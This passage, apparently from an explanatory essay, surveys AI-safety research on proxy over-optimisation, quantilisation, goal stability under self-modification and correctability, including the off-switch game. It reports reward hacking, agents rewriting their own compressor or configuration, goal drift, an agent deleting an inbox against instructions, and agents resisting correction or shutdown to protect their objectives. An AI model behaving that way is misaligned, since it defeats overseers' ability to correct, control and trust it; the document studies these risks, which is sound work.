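If the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, the penalty can fail completely. Kwa and colleagues prove that some models can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward while diverging arbitrarily little from the original. When the heavy tail comes only from the error, such a model may be no more useful than the original. It behaves normally nearly all the time but very occasionally produces an output with an extremely high reward. With the heavy-tailed error in the table, a model that produced an error above 1,000 once in every thousand outputs would raise its average score by about 1.5, at a divergence of about 0.014. If the errors were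 a thousand times larger and a thousand times rarer, the gain would be the same but the divergence would fall to about 0.00003.

The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. It does not assume that error and value are independent, whereas the reassuring half of the result does. If the two are independent, both have thin tails and value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty lets true value grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models break the independence condition. They also give an example in which the errors have thin tails and average zero at every level of value, but are large only for mediocre outputs. Strong optimisation then selects mediocre outputs, and value returns to its starting point.

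They looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. Rewards for random text and for text from a language model mostly looked like a bell curve, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. If the best input from this search were used 1% of the time, the average reward would rise by only 0.026, at a divergence of about 13. These reward models showed no clear sign of the problem, but the search could not cover every possible input.

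### Are complexity scores heavy-tailed?

This is an open question, and the answer may differ between measures. A file's Kolmogorov complexity can hardly exceed its length, so scores for files of a fixed size have no long upper tail. This limit gives little protection, because nearly every random file scores within a few bits of the maximum and is worthless. If a system can decide how much storage to build, only its resources limit the score.

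Logical depth looks more dangerous, because when programs are typed at random, its tail is far heavier than the one in the table. A particular program of n bits turns up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the slowest programs of that length that halt run for a Busy Beaver number of steps. The chance of an enormous running time therefore shrinks more slowly than any computable function that falls to zero, and some of these slow programs produce correspondingly deep outputs.

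Any real machine has limited time and memory, which puts a ceiling on the score. A score with a ceiling can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues point out that it can behave as if it were when its range is large enough. A real system would also choose among plans it had thought of rather than among random programs, so the harm would depend on how often those plans had a huge gap between depth and value. The theory of depth doesn't cover how often that would happen.

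### What measurements of reward models show

Researchers have measured over-optimisation in reward models much more closely than in complexity scores. In the best-known early study, Gao and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 models. Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimised answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

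The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. When they picked the best of n answers, the gain in gold score followed

gain = d (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the proxy. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

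Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal effects, because regressional effects alone would have kept it rising. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem, but a KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Larger language models didn't over-optimise more, though the researchers compared only two sizes. They warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so the curves might not hold for more capable systems.

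The pattern has since appeared in other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods without a separate reward model. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and the language model exploited this so much that training collapsed.

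Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with newer models. They varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and chose from up to 8,192 answers to each question. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Taken at face value, 500 times as much data raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%, and the permitted divergence should grow no faster than the logarithm of the amount of data. Their theory treats the true rewards as draws from a bell curve, and its good fit to the data is mildly reassuring about tails. But the experiment used a model in place of human judgement, so it could not detect errors in the gold model itself.

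Optimisation can do harm much sooner when the reward depends on superficial features. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model earned more reward at each of three early checkpoints, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a test of 320 questions at the end of training, it got 141 wrong that it had originally got right, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

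*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. It also shows that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount can avoid the catastrophe and still produce valuable results. A moving reward is not automatically an exception, because its total can itself be a fixed function of history. The remedies below mostly try to limit how hard a system optimises, without changing the measure.

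### Choosing at random from the best options

One remedy is *quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the alignment research institute where Taylor worked, illustrates the problem with an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a *base distribution*, such as the actions people normally take, ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top share q, instead of taking the highest-scoring action.

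The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* sets out Taylor's results. If the hidden costs are never negative,

expected cost for the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost for the base distribution

This is true because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Suppose an AI must choose among building plans like those human engineers draw up, and ranks them by complexity. One plan in 10,000 would fill the region with useless noise generators and do 100 units of damage, while the others would do none. The average damage from a human plan is then 0.01 units. In the worst case, the harmful plans also score highest.

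| AI chooses at random from | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected damage in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 0 | 0.01 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.1 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1 |
| Top 0.01% | 3.96 | 100 |

The scores in the table are calculated for a bell curve. Going from the top 1% to the top 0.01% raises the average score by about half and the possible damage a hundredfold. Picking the highest-scoring of n plans drawn at random from the base distribution limits damage in a similar way. The chosen plan can't do more damage than all n plans put together, so its expected damage is at most n times that of a single random plan.

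Taylor also proved that no other method offers a better guarantee for the same score. But the guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, and it weakens when a plan involves many choices. If a system makes 20 successive choices, each from the better half of the options, the limit on total harm is about a million times the harm under the base distribution. The guarantee also fails if hidden effects can be enormously good as well as bad. Ordinary behaviour might then look acceptable only because its hidden benefits offset its harms, and the quantiliser could keep the harms and lose the benefits. *When to use quantilization* concludes that, in such cases, only copying the base distribution gives any guarantee.

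A quantiliser is safe because it stays close to familiar behaviour, but it gives up the exceptional results that people might most want from a powerful system. A moving-reward objective does not provide this protection, and rewarding novelty works against it by favouring the rarest actions, about which people have the least evidence.

### Aiming for enough

Another option is to accept any outcome whose score passes a threshold. This permits moderate plans, but it also permits the highest-scoring plan and the other extreme plans it was meant to rule out. Setting a high threshold does not help much either. Kwa and colleagues show that if errors are independent of value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than value does, an agent that picks at random from everything above a very high threshold gets no more value than it would without optimising.

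*Aspiration-based designs* require the expected score to equal a target, so overshooting is as much a failure as falling short. At each step, the agent calculates the lowest and highest totals it could still expect to reach. It picks one action with an expected total below the target and one with an expected total above it, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the overall expected total equal the target. If the target is 7 and the two actions have expected totals of 4 and 16, it takes the first with probability 3/4.

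Setting a target for the average does not prevent harm by itself. An agent told to keep a region's expected complexity at 100 could toss a coin to decide whether to clear the region completely or fill it with machinery that scores 200. But many plans usually meet a target, whereas often only one reaches the maximum, so designers can favour plans with predictable results or small side effects. They give up any benefit above the target, and their tests for predictability and side effects are also imperfect measures.

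A moving reward has no level that counts as enough. A designer could set one, such as 1,000 bits of compression progress a day, which would give the system much less reason to take over the earth's resources. But the system would still have no reason to prefer astronomy to the encryption device, which could meet the daily target in a fraction of a second.

### Caps, diminishing rewards and budgets

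Capping the reward for each outcome removes the incentive to seek extremely high scores. Kwa and colleagues say this prevents the failure they describe. The cap has to apply to each outcome because, if it applies only to the average, a model can reach it with a few extreme outputs and then concentrate on reducing its KL penalty.

Caps also hide real differences. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. A commenter on *when to use quantilization* suggests pass/fail grading for teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores, because good teachers could pass without teaching to the test and so might not bother to do it. The reply points out that this argument doesn't limit how much the other teachers would cheat.

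Diminishing rewards weaken the incentive to keep raising a score, but they can't correct a bad ranking of options. If a designer replaces a score with its logarithm, the option with the highest score still ranks first. The change affects choices only when the system weighs risks or divides its effort among several sources of reward.

Moving-reward objectives already have diminishing returns for repetition. They spread effort over many kinds of thing, so one mistaken score has less effect on the whole outcome. But the total reward has no cap, and a system rewarded for each new kind of event has a reason to cause every kind of disaster within its reach once, whereas a system that maximises a fixed score causes a particular disaster only if doing so helps to raise that score.

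One informal proposal is to limit a curious AI to using, say, 1% of its resources on any single project. The person who suggested this admitted to having no consistent definition of a project. If every telescope is a separate project, the AI can cover the earth with telescopes without breaking the rule. If all astronomy is one project, the rule might stop useful work, and if all learning is one project, the AI can use only 1% of its resources in total. Novelty search has the same difficulty in deciding which behaviours count as different, but here the AI benefits from choosing a definition that loosens the limit.

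The rule also lets the AI use more as it acquires more resources, and 1% of a planet's resources is still a great deal. A fixed limit on total energy or computing time, which moving rewards don't provide, would avoid both problems. But the AI would miss whatever it could have learned with more, and somebody would have to enforce the limit against an AI that would learn more by evading it. The limit also wouldn't guarantee that any harm is moderate, since releasing a dangerous virus might take very little energy.

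### Combining several measures

Averaging several measures helps if their errors are independent. Suppose there are four measures, and the errors in each vary as much as true value does. Half of a high score on one measure then represents real value, compared with 80% of a high score on the average of all four. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four measures raises the share only to about 62%, and adding more measures could never raise it above 67%.

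In practice, different reward models often make correlated errors. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that reward models with the same original training make related mistakes, and that language models acting as judges favour their own writing. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias in a reward model shifts optimisation pressure to other biases. Developers can also retrain the reward model periodically, but Wang and colleagues report that each round brings a smaller improvement than the last.

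Averaging several measures gives little protection when their errors are heavy-tailed, because one enormous error can outweigh all the other measures. Requiring an option to do well on every measure is safer. With the heavy-tailed errors in the earlier example, one option in 4,800 has an error above 10 on any given measure. If the errors are independent, only about one in 23 million has an error that large on both of two measures. The drawback is that one low score is enough to reject a good idea, and this is most likely to happen to the unusual ideas that a search for novelty is meant to find.

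Moving-reward objectives do not provide this kind of cross-check, and adding more measures of complexity would provide only a weak one. Requiring high scores for logical depth, sophistication and epiplexity together would rule out a disk full of noise, but not an intricate world full of misery. Ruling out that world would require at least one measure that is about people.

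## Would the objective stay the same as the system learns and changes?

Even a good combination of measures, including one about people, would have to keep working as the system changed. An objective is *stable* if it keeps favouring the same kinds of outcome as the system learns, grows or rewrites itself. A paperclip maximiser's objective is stable if it always favours making paperclips, but a system interested in new things is supposed to change what it studies. Its objective may still be stable if it studies beetles this year and proteins next year, but would be unstable if it began by learning about people through conversation and later came to prefer dissecting them.

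The objective can change even if its formula stays the same. The formula's scores can change because the system describes the world differently, or because the learner whose progress it measures has changed. A system may also rewrite the formula itself.

### When the description of the world changes

An agent's *ontology* is the set of objects and states in its model of the world. If its goal refers to those objects, the goal may become unclear when the agent adopts a better model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). In one example, an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer tell which states meet its goal.

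A complexity score can have the same problem. Suppose an agent scores walls by the number of bits needed to describe them. Its camera reports only whether each of a wall's 1,000 tiles is mostly light or mostly dark. One wall is a mosaic of plain light and dark tiles in an irregular design. The other is covered in random light and dark dots, about three-quarters of them light. The agent then gets a better camera that records 100 dots in every tile.

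| Wall | Bits with the old camera | Bits with the new camera |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Random speckle | A few | About 81,000 |

The agent would protect the mosaic with the old camera but paint speckle over it with the new one, although neither the formula nor the walls had changed. Switching programming languages changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but that guarantee compares descriptions of the same data, and the new camera supplies different data. A measure that ignored noise would avoid this mistake, but it could still depend on the encoding, as epiplexity did with the reordered chess games.

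De Blanc proposes translating the goal by matching each state in the new model to states in the old one. Matched states should give the same predictions about what the agent will see and what its actions will do. In his test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then discovers that there are five. A simple search program matched the two ends correctly and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle ones, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. If its goal had been the third of the four positions, the new middle position would have been worth about half as much as the goal.

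De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. It would also limit what a curious agent could find interesting. Translating every new picture of a wall back into light and dark tiles would save the mosaic, but the agent would ignore a fine engraving that only the new camera could see. Someone would have to decide which of the new details should count.

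Another solution is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which keep the same form when its model changes. Compression progress is defined this way. But de Blanc objects that people care about the outside world, and that an agent may manipulate the signal that represents it. The encryption device is an example of such manipulation. He also doesn't say what should happen when the agent's sensors are replaced, as in the example of the walls.

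### When the observer changes

Whether something is novel and learnable depends on who is observing it. As an AI learns, what it can still learn from may move further from anything people understand or care about. This can happen even when the formula works as intended, because familiar things are supposed to stop earning reward.

Using a separate model as the judge does not necessarily stop the objective from changing. Suppose the judge prefers designs one step beyond those it knows, and its developers retrain it only on the designs it chose. After 50 rounds it is 50 steps from where it started, though no single round looked alarming. If each round of retraining gives a tenth of the weight to ratings from people whose tastes have not changed, the judge never gets more than nine steps away. But if people's tastes also move slightly towards the judge's in each round, both keep moving forever.

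Sheth and colleagues argue in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* that long exposure to a system's products could change social norms, so that people adapt to the machine rather than the reverse. Comparing the system with current human opinion would not reveal this change. But some change is desirable, since people often learn to appreciate new music or mathematics. Holding the system to a fixed copy of today's tastes would prevent both harmful drift and ordinary cultural change.

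Some evidence suggests that current AI agents drift from their objectives, but it does not come from agents rewarded for interestingness. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models and found that they readily broke instructions that conflicted with strongly held values such as security and privacy. Violations tended to increase as the agents encountered more arguments for breaking the instructions. The study covered only three pairs of values and provided little evidence about causes. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites work by Shao and colleagues on agents that change themselves. Training on their own output made agents less likely to refuse unsafe requests, and accumulated experience could override their original constraints.

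### When the system can rewrite itself

The usual argument that a goal will survive self-modification comes from Steve Omohundro. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future versions pursue it too, so it has a reason to keep the goal unchanged. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) found in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that whether this argument holds depends on how the agent evaluates its future. In their model, every action affects the world and also sets the agent's next *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, or its next *utility function*, which scores outcomes. They compare three kinds of agent.

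| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Attitude to changing itself | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Current or future | Wants to make every outcome score highly | May care only about survival |
| Ignorant | Its current one | Current | Indifferent | May damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its current one | Future | Avoids changes that lower its current score | Resists correction by people |

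Suppose a curious agent scores each step from 0 to 1, and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. Studying the world scores 0.6 a step, for a total of 6. The agent could instead redefine "interesting" to include everything, even a blank wall. A hedonistic agent would judge its future by the new definition. It would expect a score of 1 at every step, for a total of 10, so it would make the change. A realistic agent would judge its future by its present definition. It would predict that after the change it would settle for a blank wall and learn very little, perhaps scoring 0.1 a step for a total of 1, so it would leave the definition alone.

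Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its utility function, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are equally good by that function. Bill Hibbard had proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but his agent changed itself only if the change was a strict improvement. The newer theorem also covers agents that choose freely between equally good options.

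The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent's utility function and its beliefs about the world cannot depend on its modifications to itself.
- The agent must know what each modification would do.
- The result covers only situations that the agent actually reaches. A later policy might act badly in others.
- The agent may still tamper with the inputs to its utility function. A chess program that keeps its goal of winning could alter the board software to report false wins.

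Compression progress breaks the first condition if the agent can rewrite its own compressor. Suppose the agent already knows that a screen shows only zeros. It can set its compressor to store everything seen so far as "all zeros" but record each new bit in full. The next million zeros then take up a million bits. The agent extends "all zeros" to cover them, gains nearly a million bits of compression progress, and goes back to recording new bits in full. It can repeat this forever without an encryption device or any change to the reward formula. A designer could prevent this by stopping the agent from changing its compressor, but then the agent could not improve itself by rewriting how it learns.

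Self-modification can also damage an agent's ability to learn. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers an agent that changes itself only after proving that the change will immediately raise its utility. The change may still let the agent use such a wide range of models that it can fit its existing data without learning anything that applies to new cases. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends this point to human feedback, which is also a limited set of examples. An agent that had changed itself in this way might obey each correction without applying it more widely.

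### Protecting the formula, errors included

The theorem about realistic agents is reassuring only if the original formula is right. If the formula scores noise too highly, a realistic agent has as much reason to protect that error as the rest of the formula. Everitt and colleagues say such an agent will resist designers who try to correct its utility function. They add that if designers build it to learn its values gradually, it may rewrite itself to stop learning, because any later change would be a loss by its present values. It may also stop exploring if it explores only as a means to something else, though a direct reward for novelty would give it a reason to continue.

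If the formula can change, its errors aren't permanent, but its good parts can also be lost. If a written rule governs the changes, the agent has the same reason to protect that rule as it would a fixed formula. Without such a rule, nothing in the agent favours good changes over bad ones. An objective that responds to people's judgement could do better, but only if the agent lets people keep changing the objective.

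A recent experiment shows how instructions can change when an agent can edit them. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave coding agents short statements of values and had them improve programs over 15 sessions. One, called openness, told the agent to prefer bold changes to safe adjustments, while another, called conservation, favoured caution. When the researchers restored the original statements before every session, openness generally led to larger, more complex programs and higher scores across six tasks.

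On one task, drawing a polygon under constraints, the researchers also let agents revise their own values. The score differences between sets of values shrank to about a third of their previous size. Agents that started with openness did worse than before, and those that started with conservation did better. In a preliminary analysis, most of the revised value statements had become specific to the task and had grown to several times their original length.

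An instruction to be bold therefore lost some of its effect once the agent could edit it. But the experiment measured performance on a programming task, not whether the agents remained safe or kept pursuing good outcomes. The statements were also only guidance, and the score the agents were trying to raise stayed the same throughout.

### An agent that chooses its own goals

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, describes an agent that regularly changes its goals but uses a fixed rule to choose them. Each goal is a state to reach, and it earns a reward of 1 when the agent reaches it. Let V be the reward the agent can really expect from pursuing a goal, with later rewards counting for less, and let V̂ be the agent's own estimate of V. The agent chooses goals by *expected prediction error*, which simplifies to

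U = V − V̂

The agent therefore prefers goals at which it can do better than it expects. Suppose it has four to choose from:

| Goal | V | V̂ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the next room, already mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Reach the ceiling without a ladder, impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb the ladder, learnable | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Open the safe, harder than it looks | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The agent chooses the ladder. As it practises, its estimate rises to 0.6, U falls to 0, and it moves on to something else. This is close to what stability requires, because the agent's goals change while its reason for choosing them stays the same.

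Gershman wants such a rule to meet five criteria. It should cover a wide range of goals without getting stuck in a loop, and expand that range efficiently. It should reuse calculations the agent already makes, be hard to game by self-deception, and not depend heavily on how designers describe the agent's situation. A hedonistic agent that made everything rewarding would achieve nothing under this rule, because it would come to expect the rewards and U would be 0.

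Deliberately learning slowly would keep U high. Gershman answers this with a version of the rule that also rewards success directly:

score = V − (1 − α)V̂

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. Gershman argues that an agent that learned slowly would succeed less often and so lower V. This argument holds if the agent needs accurate estimates to act well. But if the agent could lower V̂ and keep its skill, its score would rise. For example, with α at 0.25, the mastered ladder scores 0.15, but it would score 0.6 and become attractive again if the agent reset its estimate to 0 and could still climb.

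The rule, the value of α and the set of possible goals all stay fixed. Gershman points out that this setup can be rewritten as an ordinary decision problem with a larger description of the agent's situation. The agent would therefore have the usual reason to protect the rule. If the agent began to describe the world differently, the rule would still make sense, but its list of possible goals might need to be translated into the new terms.

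The rule doesn't distinguish between kinds of goal, so an agent would be as likely to choose locking people out of a room as climbing a ladder if it could improve as much at either. Gershman also argues that people efficiently pursue the goals they choose, however arbitrary those goals are. He cites a man who had visited 46,495 pubs, and people with drug addictions who plan skilfully to get drugs. A stable rule for choosing goals could therefore produce a capable agent with harmful goals. Gershman says the idea is not yet a practical algorithm, and nobody knows how well it would work with a very large set of goals.

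### Can one safety check certify a changing system?

If a system's goals can change, a test may soon be out of date. Sheth and colleagues made this argument in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* and gave it a formal statement in the 2026 version, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. Let m(A) be how far item A departs from human values, ε the largest acceptable departure, and M_t what an observer knows at time t. The claim can then be written as

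E[m(A_t) | M_t] ≤ ε does not imply E[m(A_t′) | M_t] ≤ ε for every later time t′

A certificate can use only what people knew when they issued it, so the observer's knowledge stays fixed at time t. Sheth and colleagues make a parallel claim about safety, but acknowledge that neither claim follows from novelty and learnability alone. The argument also needs the premise that a system's goals or products can move away from human values as it develops. The argument shows that a certificate may expire, but not that every open-ended system will become dangerous.

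They expect trouble because the system will meet situations that its original training did not cover, and because parts that are safe separately may behave badly together. They also cite OpenClaw, an agent system whose users can add new skills. It reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch, while its registry grew to more than 5,400 skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. A check at launch could not have covered skills that did not yet exist, though this example involves a growing collection of tools, not an AI whose goals changed.

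The paper does not seem to have drawn a direct published reply, but it answers several objections itself. One is that groups of AI agents may learn to cooperate without outside control. The paper replies that cooperation in a controlled setting is poor evidence about a system that runs for a long time with few constraints. Another is that constraints may not work, or may remove the benefits of open-ended systems. The paper replies that it calls for early analysis of risks, not a general limit on development. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) agrees that systems that extend their own standards of evaluation are hard to constrain, but it differs on timing, arguing that work on safety and capability should proceed together, "not in sequence".

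An alternative is to certify the process that changes the system. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) studies agents whose language model stays fixed while their prompts, tools and code change. Its guarantees cover measured reward, and they extend to what people really want only under an additional condition. It also assumes that users give every version of the agent the same mix of tasks, which would not be true of an open-ended system that chose its own tasks.

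Developers can also repeat the check. *SAHOO* (2026) measures how far an agent's goals have drifted after each round of self-improvement and stops the process if the drift passes a threshold. Its thresholds were based on a trial of six tasks and people's judgements of what counted as drift. An open-ended system is supposed to change, so its developers would need new judgements about which changes are acceptable as it moves into unfamiliar areas.

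## How could the objective be corrected while it is in use?

Repeating a safety check helps only if people can act on what it finds. *Refinement* means changing an objective in the light of the errors it produces, as Whidden did when his *Pokémon* agent stayed in one part of the starting town. He could stop the game, edit the reward and start again. Correcting an agent that is already acting in the world requires more:

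- The error has to show before its effects become irreversible.
- Someone has to recognise it as an error.
- The system has to accept the change.
- The correction has to generalise beyond the case that prompted it.

### Would a complexity reward meet these conditions?

Some errors would be easy to undo. Someone could quickly erase noise that a system had written to spare disks, but nobody could restore an old forest it had cleared to make room for something more intricate. By Bennett's slow growth law, deep things rarely come quickly from shallow ones, so the losses that matter most on this measure are also the hardest to repair.

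People may have very little time to react. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent built on OpenClaw that had access to a user's email and had been told to ask before acting. Its software discarded that instruction while condensing a long history to save memory. The agent then began deleting the inbox, and the user could not stop it remotely.

Errors are also harder to recognise when a system is supposed to produce surprises. Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful, and harmful outputs always look surprising. If only 1% of an ordinary system's harmless outputs look surprising, about one surprise in 11 is harmful, and a reviewer can investigate every surprise. If 90% of a novelty-seeking system's harmless outputs look surprising, only about one surprise in 900 is harmful, and the reviewer needs some other sign of harm. Errors can therefore go unnoticed for some time. In another case that Sheth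 and colleagues cite, an OpenClaw agent set up a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

The system may not accept the change either. An agent that wants complexity for its own sake has the same reason to protect its formula as an agent with any other goal, because under a different formula it would stop pursuing what it wants now.

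Corrections are especially hard to generalise when the reward is for novelty, because people base corrections on cases they have seen, while the system is rewarded for finding different ones. If people forbid ten kinds of dangerous experiment, an eleventh kind is newer than any of them and may get a higher reward. To write a broader rule, people would need to know what caused the original error. Sheth and colleagues point out that small early differences in an open-ended process can have cascading effects, so rerunning the process with one thing changed may not reveal the cause.

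### What updating the goal can achieve

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a mathematical model to show when correction would work. The model describes the world by a list of attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), each with a lowest possible level. True value U(s) rises with every attribute. Limited resources allow only states with C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C also rises with every attribute. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and the system keeps changing the world to maximize it.

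The following small version uses an example from the philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Let x be the amount of complexity in the world and y the amount of well-being, with

U = x + y and 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each extra unit of either attribute takes twice as many resources as the one before. The world starts with x = 2 and y = 4, which uses all the resources. The system is rewarded for complexity alone, and it reduces well-being only when it needs the resources.

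| State of the world | Complexity | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Best possible balance | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| Optimisation continues | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| End, if well-being cannot go below 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| End, if well-being can fall to −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |

Rewarding complexity helps at first, because complexity is scarce and easy to add. Later, the system gives up a lot of well-being for very little extra complexity. The last two rows show that the eventual loss depends mainly on how bad the neglected attribute can get.

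Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. Their main condition is that, for every level of true value, the possible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, going too far in any direction either exhausts the resources or makes the world worse than that level. Under this condition, optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually push true value below any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

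Neth has two objections to the theorem. The first is that the omitted attributes may not be able to fall far enough. If the example started with x = 2 and y = 2, leaving many resources unused, maximising complexity would raise true value from 4 to 4.25. The second is that the theorem's condition rules out any measure of value with a worst possible level, although optimising a proxy can do harm under such measures too.

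He suggests a different condition: some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. The condition holds in the example, where the starting world is worth 6 and no world with well-being at 0 is worth more than 4.25. It would also hold for a real complexity reward that omitted human survival, if no amount of complexity could make up for extinction. None of these results establishes how soon the harm would come.

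In the second half of their paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let people intervene. At regular intervals, people look at the state of the world and either keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off. They choose what to include by each attribute's *sensitivity*:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is the true value gained per unit of resources spent on it. If the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, small improvements in the proxy also improve true value. In the example, people should ask for complexity until it reaches 3.32, when both attributes are equally sensitive. If complexity rises by 0.5 between checks, they will see at 3.5 that they have gone slightly too far, and can switch the system off with a true value of 6.62. If it rises by 2 between checks, the entire gain is gone by the first check.

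The guarantee of improvement requires that the system change the world slowly compared with how often people check, and that it not hinder them from updating the proxy. The system must also be efficient, meaning that it doesn't destroy something people value without putting the resources this frees into the proxy. Without this last assumption, the system could sacrifice an enormous amount of well-being for a tiny gain in complexity, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the world approaches the best possible state if the system can leave every omitted attribute unchanged and the proxy always contains the most and the least sensitive attributes.

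The model assumes that people can see errors, that the system accepts changes, and that people can reverse any mistake by asking for the attribute they neglected. The last assumption would fail if a mistake killed someone or wiped out a species. Each proxy has to work only near the current state of the world, which avoids the problem of generalising, but people must keep supervising for as long as the system runs.

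Neth mainly criticises this remedy for requiring people to measure every attribute and its effect on true value. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. The criticism is fair, though people can often make a local comparison without a complete formula. For example, they can tell that a hungry town needs food more than a second library. But such comparisons would be hardest in unfamiliar situations, which a novelty reward favours.

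### Training the judge with human feedback

Zhang and colleagues propose *open-endedness with human feedback*, a practical way to keep updating a proxy such as the one OMNI uses to judge which tasks are interesting. Developers would start with a language model that already captures a lot about what interests people, ask people to evaluate its judgments, and retrain it on their answers as often as necessary. The proposal follows the method used to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, which relied on people recognising a good backflip because they couldn't easily define one.

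In a search like OMNI's, the developers control the judge and the agent cannot refuse an update. The main objection to human feedback is that it covers only the outputs people see and understand. People can tell when a task is dull, but they may not notice that a fascinating design is dangerous, and a system rewarded for approval may learn to produce convincing mistakes. Asking people about harm as well as interest would help with dangers they can recognise. Zhang and colleagues suggested the method as future work but did not test it, so its success with backflips is only weak evidence that it would work for an endless stream of unfamiliar tasks.

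### A system that is unsure what people want

Another approach is to give the system a reason to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell studied this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or press the off switch. The robot wants whatever is good for the person but is unsure whether the action would be. If U is the value of the action to the person, and the person knows U, then

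E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, because the person will allow the action only if it is good. The right side is the best the robot can do by deciding alone. The robot therefore never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever the person might know better.

Suppose the action is an experiment worth either 10 or −10 to the person. The table gives the robot's expected value for each choice.

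| Robot's confidence that the experiment is good | Act now | Wait for a person who is always right | Wait for a person who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

At 60% confidence, the robot does better by waiting for the person's judgment, even if the person sometimes makes mistakes. At 95%, it should wait only if the person never makes mistakes.

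The main objection to this approach is that the robot's reason to defer fades as it becomes confident, whether or not its confidence is justified. If every goal it considers possible is some measure of complexity, it may become certain about which measure people prefer and treat their attempts to stop it as mistakes. Eckersley, whom Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite, argued in 2018 that an AI should always keep some uncertainty in its objective. That would preserve some reason to defer, but designers would still have to ensure that the possible goals include what people want.

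Curiosity does not make an agent uncertain about its objective. A knowledge-seeking agent is unsure what the world is like, but it may be certain that knowledge is all that matters. If so, it would learn something about people from seeing someone reach for its off switch, but this would give it no reason to let them turn it off.

### What people would want on reflection

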